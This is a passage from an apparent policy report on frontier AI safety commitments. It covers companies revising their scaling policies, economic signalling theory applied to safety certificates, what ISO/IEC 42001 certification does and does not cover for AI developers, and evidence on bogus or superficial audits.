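| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The panel's values affect the grades more than they affect the percentages in Stelling and colleagues' study. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades.

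The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit, and that some cited what competitors might do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because the company publishes old versions of its policy. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the next threshold. Otherwise, it needed a further assessment and the safeguards required at that threshold.

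In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the research threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models, even if stolen, would not make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish reports that an outsider reviews. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. When it declared the research threshold met in November, the policy therefore required a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

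Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the new version to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

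OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. It had said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after its April 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said that before relaxing its requirements it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge this publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

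The competitive argument has some force, because one company's pause may achieve little if no others follow. But every company can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI worries that other developers will treat Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, however, it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises that a company won't keep.

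Some revisions make the rules stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that, with this version, the company began assessing and reducing some risks before a model reaches a critical level and raised its security standard for misuse risks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Because developers can tighten or loosen their own rules, outsiders have to judge each change by its content.

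That can be difficult even when the company is open about it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. The old rule may well have encouraged worse testing. But Anthropic broke the rule and then decided for itself that the rule was at fault, whereas an outside auditor working to a fixed standard would have recorded the breach and left the standard unchanged.

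Anthropic publishes changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy along with its reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues consider such reasons necessary for outsiders to tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening of commitments. Approval is still internal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

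Critics and defenders often respond to each other by listing what a company has done. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes an October 2026 exchange in which Nathan Calvin included the weakened pause commitment in a list of Anthropic's failings. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and pointed out that people could suspect ulterior motives behind each.

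Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead, or if its own safety measures fall short while all the relevant competitors have strong ones. Both promises depend on what it knows about competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and will have to use its own judgement.

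## When a certificate tells outsiders something: the signalling problem

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement by reading its policy. A certificate from someone else could help, but only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, beginning with the job market.

### Spence's workers

An employer usually can't tell how productive applicants will be before hiring them, but can see how much schooling they have. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) examined when schooling would help the employer identify the more productive applicants. Spence used "signal" for any visible characteristic that people can change, and argued that a signal is informative only if people with the hidden quality can acquire it with less money or effort. If schooling took the same money and effort for everyone, everyone would respond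 to the same wage offers in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing about their productivity from it.

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, whatever their schooling. A unit of schooling, counting effort as well as money, costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the schooling keeps 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than they would get without it. Only the more productive workers get the schooling, so the employer finds that schooling does indicate productivity, as it believed. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

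The signal can be accurate and still wasteful. If the two groups are equally large and nobody goes to school, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When schooling serves as a signal, both groups end up with less.

### From diplomas to certificates

An audit may cost every applicant the same, but applicants can differ in their chance of passing. A certificate then separates careful developers from careless ones if

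(careful developer's chance of passing × prize) > cost of applying > (careless developer's chance of passing × prize).

The prize is whatever a developer gains by holding the certificate, such as extra sales.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is 10, applying costs 1, and half of all developers are careful. Careful developers pass 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. Their expected prizes are 9.5 and 6, which both exceed the cost of applying, so both types apply. Out of 200 developers, 95 careful and 60 careless ones get certificates, so about 61% of certified developers are careful. A certificate should therefore raise an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful only a little, from 50% to about 61%.

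If careless developers pass only 5% of the time, their expected gain from applying is 0.5, which is less than the cost. They therefore don't apply, and every certified developer is careful.

| Careless developers' chance of passing | Who applies | Careful share of certified developers | Careful share of uncertified developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Careful only | 100% | about 5% |
| 60% | Everyone | about 61% | about 11% |
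| 95% | Everyone | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, careful and careless developers pass equally often, so the certificate gives outsiders no information, however expensive or thorough the audit was. In the middle row, a failure is more informative than a pass because it lowers an outsider's confidence by 39 points, while a pass raises it by 11. Outsiders who see only the list of companies that passed, and don't know who applied, can't tell which companies failed.

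A certification scheme can also keep careless developers out by raising the cost of applying. With a 60% pass rate, any cost between 6 and 9.5 would deter them, but careful developers would have to pay it too. Cihon and colleagues warn that overly onerous assessments may put off applicants who meet the criteria. They recommend penalising failure instead, for example through damage to the applicant's reputation. Suppose failing costs a developer 13 in lost business. A careless developer with a 60% chance of passing now expects 6 − 5.2 − 1 = −0.2, so it stays out. A careful developer fails so rarely that the penalty costs it only 0.65 on average. This works only if customers learn about failures and react to them.

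The prize also falls below 10 if the certificate becomes less reliable. Customers pay extra for a certified developer because they think it is more likely to be careful than an uncertified one. Suppose the prize is proportional to that difference in confidence. The difference is about 95 points in the top row of the table and about 50 in the middle row, so the prize falls from 10 to a little over 5. A careless developer can still expect about 3 from applying, so it still applies, and the certificate remains a weak signal. In the bottom row the difference is zero, so there is no prize and nobody should pay for the certificate.

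### Why silence isn't always bad news

If careful companies can prove they are careful, customers might assume the worst about everyone else. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains when they would be right. In one example, a seller has closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can say as little as it likes. If a box has no label, a buyer should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". If the label is "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

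With many sellers, the best one discloses its quality to stand out. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It relies on buyers being suspicious of sellers that don't disclose. Unlike Spence's argument, it doesn't require disclosure to cost some sellers more than others.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, credits this result to Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published their versions in the same year. It lists the assumptions behind the result, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. AI developers and their customers may not meet any of these three.

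When disclosure is expensive, only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile. Suppose developers' care is spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers pay each developer according to how careful they expect it to be, and an audit costs 30. A developer at 60 that pays for an audit receives 60 and keeps 30. If everyone below 60 stays silent, customers expect a silent developer to be at 30 on average and pay it 30. The developer at 60 gains nothing from an audit, and those below it would end up with less, so they stay silent and customers can't tell a developer at 59 from one at 3. For an AI company, an audit may also take staff time and risk leaking trade secrets, so a fairly careful company might decline one.

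Sellers may also not know the quality of what they sell. An AI company that has tested a model may not know whether its tests brought out everything the model can do, so it might be silent because it has nothing reliable to report. Forcing it to publish doesn't necessarily help. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which mandatory disclosure leads sellers to collect less information. A drug company that had to publish every study of side effects might run fewer of them, and an AI company that had to publish every alarming test result might test less.

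Finally, buyers may not be suspicious enough of missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Those who withheld it had, on average, predicted this correctly. A laboratory game is very different from a hospital choosing an AI supplier, and professional buyers may well be more sceptical, but they too get little feedback on safety against rare disasters.

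Dranove and Jin also give reasons why a company might not disclose its quality even when it is good. A company with a good result this year may worry that it will have to keep publishing when its results get worse. Cigarette makers have avoided discussing long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because the subject could reduce demand for all cigarettes. An AI company that advertised strong safeguards against biological weapons misuse would likewise remind customers that its models might help someone make such a weapon.

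For these reasons, a company's silence is hard to interpret. By Grossman's reasoning, the four companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey had something to hide, but they may instead have disliked the institute's aims or thought that no customer would notice.

### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

The argument so far depends on the certifier reporting what it finds, but a profit-maximizing certifier may have a reason not to. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in a range of markets a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

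The same scale from 0 to 100 helps explain this surprising result. Suppose first that the certifier publishes each seller's exact score. A seller pays for this only if its score is higher than the fee. The certifier therefore earns the most by charging 50, which half the sellers pay, for an average of 25 per seller in the market.

Now suppose that the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller above a tiny minimum quality, and that buyers think an uncertified product is worthless. Buyers pay 50 for a certified product, since that is the average quality, and every seller will pay a fee of almost 50 to avoid being uncertified. The certifier earns twice as much, and buyers learn almost nothing. The sellers were getting 50 each before the certifier arrived, and now keep almost none of it.

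Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a seller with a score of 90 gets only 50 for its certified product, so it would pay a rival certifier to publish its exact score. The average quality of the remaining group then falls, so the next-best sellers have the same reason to leave. But competition doesn't always help, because companies may look for a lenient certifier, especially if they choose and pay the certifier themselves.

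*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) extends the analysis to sellers that choose their products' quality. A certifier gives them more reason to improve, but quality stays below what it would be if buyers were fully informed about it.

Real certifiers often give only a pass or a fail. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, typically keeps exact results confidential. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives exact figures. A company with a middling result might apply for a simple pass but refuse to have a score of 55 published, so a scheme with exact scores could attract fewer applicants and leave the public knowing less. Pass-or-fail results therefore don't prove that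 certifiers are holding back information for profit.

Safety certificates for AI developers could have the problem Lizzeri described if one certifier dominated and customers came to expect certification. Developers barely above the minimum would gain the most from a certificate, and the most careful could not show that they had done more. An audit report with detailed findings would give outsiders more information than the certificate alone.

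### Two tests of whether certificates work as signals

A certificate works as a signal only if buyers reward it and the companies that hold it are better than those that don't. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately.

*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over eleven years and found that certified factories grew faster after certification. Improvements in how the factories operated didn't explain the extra growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers, as we would expect if buyers use the certificate in place of information they lack. This pattern is stronger evidence of signalling than the growth alone. But factories chose whether to seek certification, and some may have done so because they already expected to expand. The growth also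 shows at most that buyers valued the certificate, which they can do even when it doesn't deserve it.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looked at whether certified websites behaved better than others. It covered about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs automatically visited websites, gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The programs also installed the software that sites offered and scanned it for spyware.

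Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A customer who knew nothing else about two sites would have done better to choose the one without the seal. The seal was still associated with untrustworthiness after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and in a separate comparison of sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

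Edelman used a version of the test in the table above, under which a certificate should increase an outsider's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. An undemanding audit alone would make the two rates equal, so untrustworthy sites must also have been more likely to apply. A likely reason is that well-known shops already have their customers' trust and need a seal less than dubious ones do.

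A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy, although chance could explain much of the difference with numbers this small. The two schemes charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so price can't explain the difference. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

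Edelman's results have some weaknesses. SiteAdvisor didn't measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the "untrustworthy" sites may have met the standard (an example of what earlier sections call means-ends decoupling). Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so SiteAdvisor's tests are a fair measure of what they cared about. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

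TRUSTe (2006) had already disputed the finding after an earlier version circulated, saying that 12% of applicants on average didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding. A 12% failure rate isn't informative unless one knows which applicants failed, and a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. But the seal may have made its holders better than they would otherwise have been, and Edelman's comparison can't rule this out.

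If users had learned from experience, the seal should have lost its value and disappeared. Edelman suggests that some users learned slowly or trusted the seal naively. The first members were mostly reputable companies, which gave the seal a good name that later members could benefit from. Historical membership lists fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no data on how the early members behaved at the time and assumed that sites hadn't changed since.

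### What this means for AI developers

An AI developer's safety certificate would have several audiences, and they would reward it differently. A hospital can buy from another company, an insurer can charge more, an investor can withhold money, and a government can refuse a contract or a licence. People who never use the product can do little directly, although they would face some of the worst dangers.

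This weakens the prize, unlike in Spence's job market, where the employer who pays for a productive worker also gets the work. A hospital benefits if its AI supplier protects patient records, so it has reason to pay more for that protection. It gains hardly more than anyone else if the supplier prevents a stranger from using a model to make a biological weapon. Customers may therefore offer only a small prize for the precautions that matter most to society. In the illustrative example, if the prize were 1 instead of 10, even a careful developer would expect only 0.95 from applying and would not apply. Governments, insurers or investors would have to supply the rest of the prize.

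An auditor's fee is unlikely to distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones, since any large developer can afford it. The certificate is informative only if careless developers find the audit hard to pass, or must do work that careful ones have already done. For example, if an audit requires complete records of past safety decisions, a company that has kept them only has to hand them over, while one that hasn't would have to change how it works and wait until it has built up enough records.

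An unverified safety pledge meets neither requirement. Any company can publish one at almost no cost, and nobody can fail it. A careless developer can copy a careful one's framework nearly word for word, and if both publish one, the pledge shouldn't change a reader's confidence in either. Cihon and colleagues describe the related worry about "ethics washing", in which AI groups announce ethical goals to improve their reputation but don't act on them. A pledge becomes more informative if someone can later check whether the company kept it, and if breaking it is expensive, for instance because the law penalises false claims.

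Grossman's article suggests warranties for qualities that are too hard to describe or verify. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can offer a warranty against breakdown, which costs less to provide if the cars are good. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for certain harms. But a warranty is only as good as the company's ability to pay, and the harms that safety frameworks mainly address could cost more than any company is worth.

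Visible sacrifices, such as OpenAI's pause on Astra work or Anthropic's delay in training its next model, are harder to imitate than pledges because losing time in a close race hurts a company. By Spence's reasoning, however, a pause distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if the careful ones lose less by pausing. They might, since they value the safety work they do during the pause. But a company whose product wasn't ready anyway would also lose little by announcing a pause, and outsiders would have trouble telling it from a careful one.

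Even with better auditors and bigger prizes, outsiders would struggle to learn whether to trust a certificate for safeguards against a rare catastrophe. In Spence's model, the employer eventually finds out how productive the workers are and stops trusting a signal that doesn't work. Customers can similarly learn whether to trust a certificate for accurate medical billing, because wrong bills turn up within months. But whether safeguards against a rare catastrophe are good or bad, years will usually pass in which nothing happens. Outsiders could therefore go on trusting a worthless certificate for much longer than TRUSTe's users did, unless they can see how the auditors tested the safeguards and how often the auditors fail companies.

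## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The main certificate an AI developer can now get for its safety management is based on ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The standard is intended for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a clinic with one AI scheduling tool.

ISO and IEC wrote the standard but leave certification to private bodies. The think tank CEPA names AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. Meta and xAI aren't on its list, which may be incomplete.

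### From scope to certificate

A developer seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate starts by defining the scope of its AI management system, meaning the products, activities and parts of the company that the system will cover. The developer chooses this scope itself.

The company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be. A separate impact assessment considers how the AI system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. Both assessments should cover the risk of break-ins.

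Next, the developer chooses controls, the measures that reduce those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, on subjects such as staff responsibilities, data, testing, event logs and suppliers. The developer can also add its own, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. It records its choices in a statement of applicability and justifies each control it leaves out. A company that buys all its models, for example, might leave out some controls on building them. Managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

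Once the system is running, the company audits itself, managers review the results and staff correct the faults. Outside auditors come only after this. As Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains, they review the company's documents in stage 1 and check in stage 2 whether it has put the system and its controls into practice. The company gets its certificate after it fixes any major non-conformity, meaning a serious failure to meet the requirements. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, the certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The company then needs a recertification audit to renew it.

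In the coding example, a stage 2 auditor might ask for the assessment of the break-in risk, the name of the manager who accepted that risk and the records of the filter's tests. If the company promised monthly tests and skipped two, the auditor should record a non-conformity. If the company decided that a large risk of break-ins was acceptable, the auditor can question its reasoning, but the standard sets no limit on how much risk a company may accept.

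### Who checks the auditor

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a rulebook that applies to management systems of every kind. It requires competent auditors, has someone outside the audit team make the certification decision, and bars certifiers from consulting on management systems. Schellman, the American firm that certified AWS, Anthropic and IBM, says that an independent committee safeguards its impartiality. Anyone can look up the status of a client's certificate in Schellman's directory.

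The general rules for bodies that certify management systems date from 2015 and include none specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds them, including what auditors of AI management systems need to know and how much time an audit should take. AWS received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

National accreditation bodies in turn examine the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), and every country with an IAF member recognises Schellman's certificates. Accreditation for the standard is newer in the United Kingdom. CEPA reports that the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

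### What the developers' certificates name and omit

AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025. The table shows what the companies say publicly about who certified them and for what.

| Company | Certifier and accreditor | Stated coverage |
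|---|---|---|
| AWS | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | No products named in the announcement |
| Microsoft, first certificate | Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Microsoft, second certificate | Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
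| Google | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| IBM | Schellman | Granite language models |

OpenAI describes a broader certification scope than Google does. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists two product families and an app, and doesn't mention Google DeepMind's work on models that have not reached any of those products. The scope in OpenAI's *Security & privacy* includes models as well as products, and covers OpenAI "as an AI producer and AI provider". ISO uses "producer" for an organization that designs, develops and tests AI, so the wording includes work done before a sale.

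It is still unclear whether the scope includes models that only OpenAI's staff use, such as Astra when its test results alarmed the company in August 2026. Customers can't check this in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) either, because it shows which products the company's security and privacy audits cover but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

IBM's certificate is much narrower in scope. It covers the management system for a single family of open models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

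The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to find. Its help centre lists the certificate in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of the free and personal versions elsewhere. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard but not the certificate's scope. Finding out whether the certificate covers a model still in training would require consulting the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its online trust centre.

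Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope. Desai runs Schellman and has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may audit AI companies, but the warning also applies to Schellman's own certificates.

The same model can also fall under several certificates. Microsoft says its second certificate covers a service that includes OpenAI's models. A-LIGN (2025) certified the software company Automation Anywhere for products that use outside models, including some from OpenAI that it gets through Microsoft. OpenAI also has its own certificate. These three certificates are not three independent checks of one model, because each audit examined how one company manages AI and the standard didn't require any of the auditors to test the model.

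A supplier's certificate doesn't cover its customers. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use the company's certification in their own assessments, but must engage an assessor to examine their own controls and Copilot setup.

### A certified process can produce a dangerous model

An auditor of a management system checks whether the company has a working process for dealing with AI risks. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this with looking at the details of specific AI applications. Google notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

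Certifiers are cautious about what such an audit can establish. When EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued Google's ISO 9001 certificate in July, it said that auditors examine only samples and that the certificate was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". ISO 9001 covers quality management, not AI, but auditors for both kinds of certificate follow ISO/IEC 17021-1.

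ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the hard decisions to the frontier developer, including which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard testers should push the model, what result is too dangerous, and whether the developer's own staff may use a model before the tests are finished. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Two developers could get the same alarming results that OpenAI got from Astra, and one could pause while the other released its model. Both could keep their certificates if they had followed their own procedures and recorded their reasons.

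ISO/IEC 42001 also largely doesn't cover protecting model weights from theft, and leaves detailed information security rules to ISO/IEC 27001. OpenAI is certified to that standard too, but describes the certificate's scope as the systems that support its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. That scope is narrower than the one it gives for ISO/IEC 42001, and it also doesn't mention unreleased models.

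A developer could close part of the gap by putting its frontier safety framework inside the certified system. The tests promised in the framework would become controls, and auditors could check that they took place. Anthropic said that its certification built on its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not say that Schellman had checked whether the company followed that policy. Even with the framework in scope, a developer would still write the framework and could change it.

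A standard with stricter content would be hard to produce. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a case study. They concluded that bodies such as ISO have strong reputations and sound procedures but struggle with contested values and the speed and complexity of AI development. They recommend that these bodies deal with well-established "trailing-edge" problems and partner with more agile institutions that write detailed technical specifications. They don't claim that their case represents all of advanced AI, but speed seems at least as serious a problem for dangerous abilities, where developers' thresholds have changed several times since ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023.

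### The case for certifying the process

Defenders of the standard can accept all this and still want companies to be certified. A certified company has to assign responsibility for risks, keep records of its decisions and correct problems found in its audits. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored don't mention internal audit, whereas a certified company has to audit itself, at least within the certificate's scope. After an accident, the records would also help investigators find out who had accepted which risk and on what evidence.

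ISO/IEC 42001 shares clause numbers, clause titles and some identical text with ISO's other management system standards, according to the assessment firm Coalfire. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 system for information security can therefore extend it to AI, and audit firms can build on their existing staff and methods. CEPA expects large companies to cope easily with an additional standard, though small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

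This argument is good where harm comes from disorganisation, for instance when nobody is responsible for complaints about biased answers, but weaker for the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. A company can have clear roles and complete records and still misjudge what its model can do, and a specialist in management systems may not be able to detect the mistake. Evidence on whether certified firms perform better at all has to come from industries with a longer record of certification.

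### The European standard and AI agent testing

In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard for quality management by companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category in the EU's AI Act that includes many systems used in hiring and lending. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but is written around specific legal duties. CEPA explains that once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the Act. Europe also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), but the two standards are not interchangeable. The Act defines "high-risk" mainly by what a system is used for, so the new standard gives little guidance on how to judge the dangerous abilities of a general-purpose model.

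American customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security, and sometimes related matters such as privacy, and gives its opinion in the report. A customer can learn more from the report than from a certificate because it describes the controls and, in the "Type 2" version, how the auditor tested them over a period. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026. SOC 2 was designed for companies that handle other people's data, not for AI.

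The start-up AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association behind SOC 2, now offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. Desai describes this as combining established audit practice with technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. This comes closer to examining the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and quarterly tests suit products that change several times a year. But a business that buys an agent mainly wants to know whether it will behave properly at work, and the answer doesn't settle whether the developer should train a more capable model.

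### Certificates without a real examination

So far this has assumed that the auditors did their job. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019), in *Faking ISO 9001 in China*, interviewed 40 experienced quality managers, consultants and auditors between 2014 and 2016 and found that many had stopped assuming it. The interviewees described four kinds of bogus certificate:

- Forgeries, in which someone has put another company's name on a real certificate.
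- Certificates from "mills" without accreditation. Some mill owners also run the accreditation body that vouches for them.
- Certificates from accredited bodies that looked at only basic, often copied, paperwork.
- Certificates for a detailed system that the staff never use, backed by invented records.

The third kind was probably the most common. Genuine certificates were so easy to get that companies had little reason to forge one. An interviewee reported an offer of certification for about €6,000. Around 70% said that auditors might do surveillance or renewal audits without visiting the company. A consultant recalled an international certifier that opened an office in China and within weeks received some 700 certificates for approval. Its American office recognised them as fakes, closed the Chinese office and reported it. Some buyers ignored suppliers' certificates and audited the suppliers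 themselves.

The study can't show how common fake certificates were, because the researchers found some interviewees through others and collected opinions and anecdotes, not a random sample of certificates. But the study does show that accreditation didn't prevent superficial audits.

E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, advertises that its ISO/IEC 42001 certification service, from first assessment to support during the stage 2 audit, is "typically completed within 2 weeks", and that every client has passed at the first attempt. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral put the average time for implementing and certifying ISO 9001 at 12 to 18 months. IBM obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in less than three months with no non-conformities, which isn't suspicious in itself, because a large company with other certified management systems has much less to build.

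AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, also found nothing to correct. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's auditors recorded no non-conformities or suggestions for improvement in 2026. These companies may be well run, but to judge that from these audits, outsiders would need to know how often the same auditors find faults elsewhere.

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. In March 2026, an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver accused it of misleading hundreds of customers. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), a leaked spreadsheet led to hundreds of draft reports, and 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve had written the auditors' conclusions before any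 independent review and had given customers minutes of board meetings that never took place. The audit firms allegedly approved these reports without doing their own checks. Blasting News' *Delve accusata di frode* (2026) puts the number of reports at 494 and lists the AI companies Lovable and Browser Use among the customers that may be affected.

Delve denied the accusations, saying that it only collects information, that independent licensed auditors issue the reports, and that what its anonymous accuser called fabricated evidence was a set of templates. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* described the dispute as unresolved. The allegations concern security and privacy compliance, not ISO/IEC 42001. But AI certificates depend on similar firms and paperwork, and software can produce policies and minutes for an AI management system just as easily.

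Buyers can detect a forged certificate, or one from a certificate mill, by looking it up in a register. Google's certificate is in the IAF's public database, and Schellman has its own directory, but some interviewees in China complained that no central register existed. A register would not expose a certificate that an accredited body had issued after a cursory look at copied paperwork. To detect that, a buyer needs the report behind the certificate. Mondaq suggests asking what the auditors examined, when they tested it, who they were and whether they had a conflict of interest.

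## Whether certified firms perform better: evidence from other industries

In industries with a long record of certification, researchers have mainly used data on injuries and pollution to test whether certified firms perform better.

If certified firms have fewer accidents, the reason may be that safer firms are more likely to seek certificates, which researchers call selection, or that the work of getting and keeping a certificate makes firms safer, which they call a treatment effect. The distinction doesn't matter to a buyer choosing between two suppliers, since the certified one is likely to be safer either way, but it does matter to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. If the difference is due only to selection, forcing careless firms to get certified won't prevent any accidents.

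### Separating selection from treatment

Suppose, with invented figures, that firms have the following numbers of injuries per 100 workers each year.

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that get the certificate | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Firms that don't | 10 | 9 | −1 |

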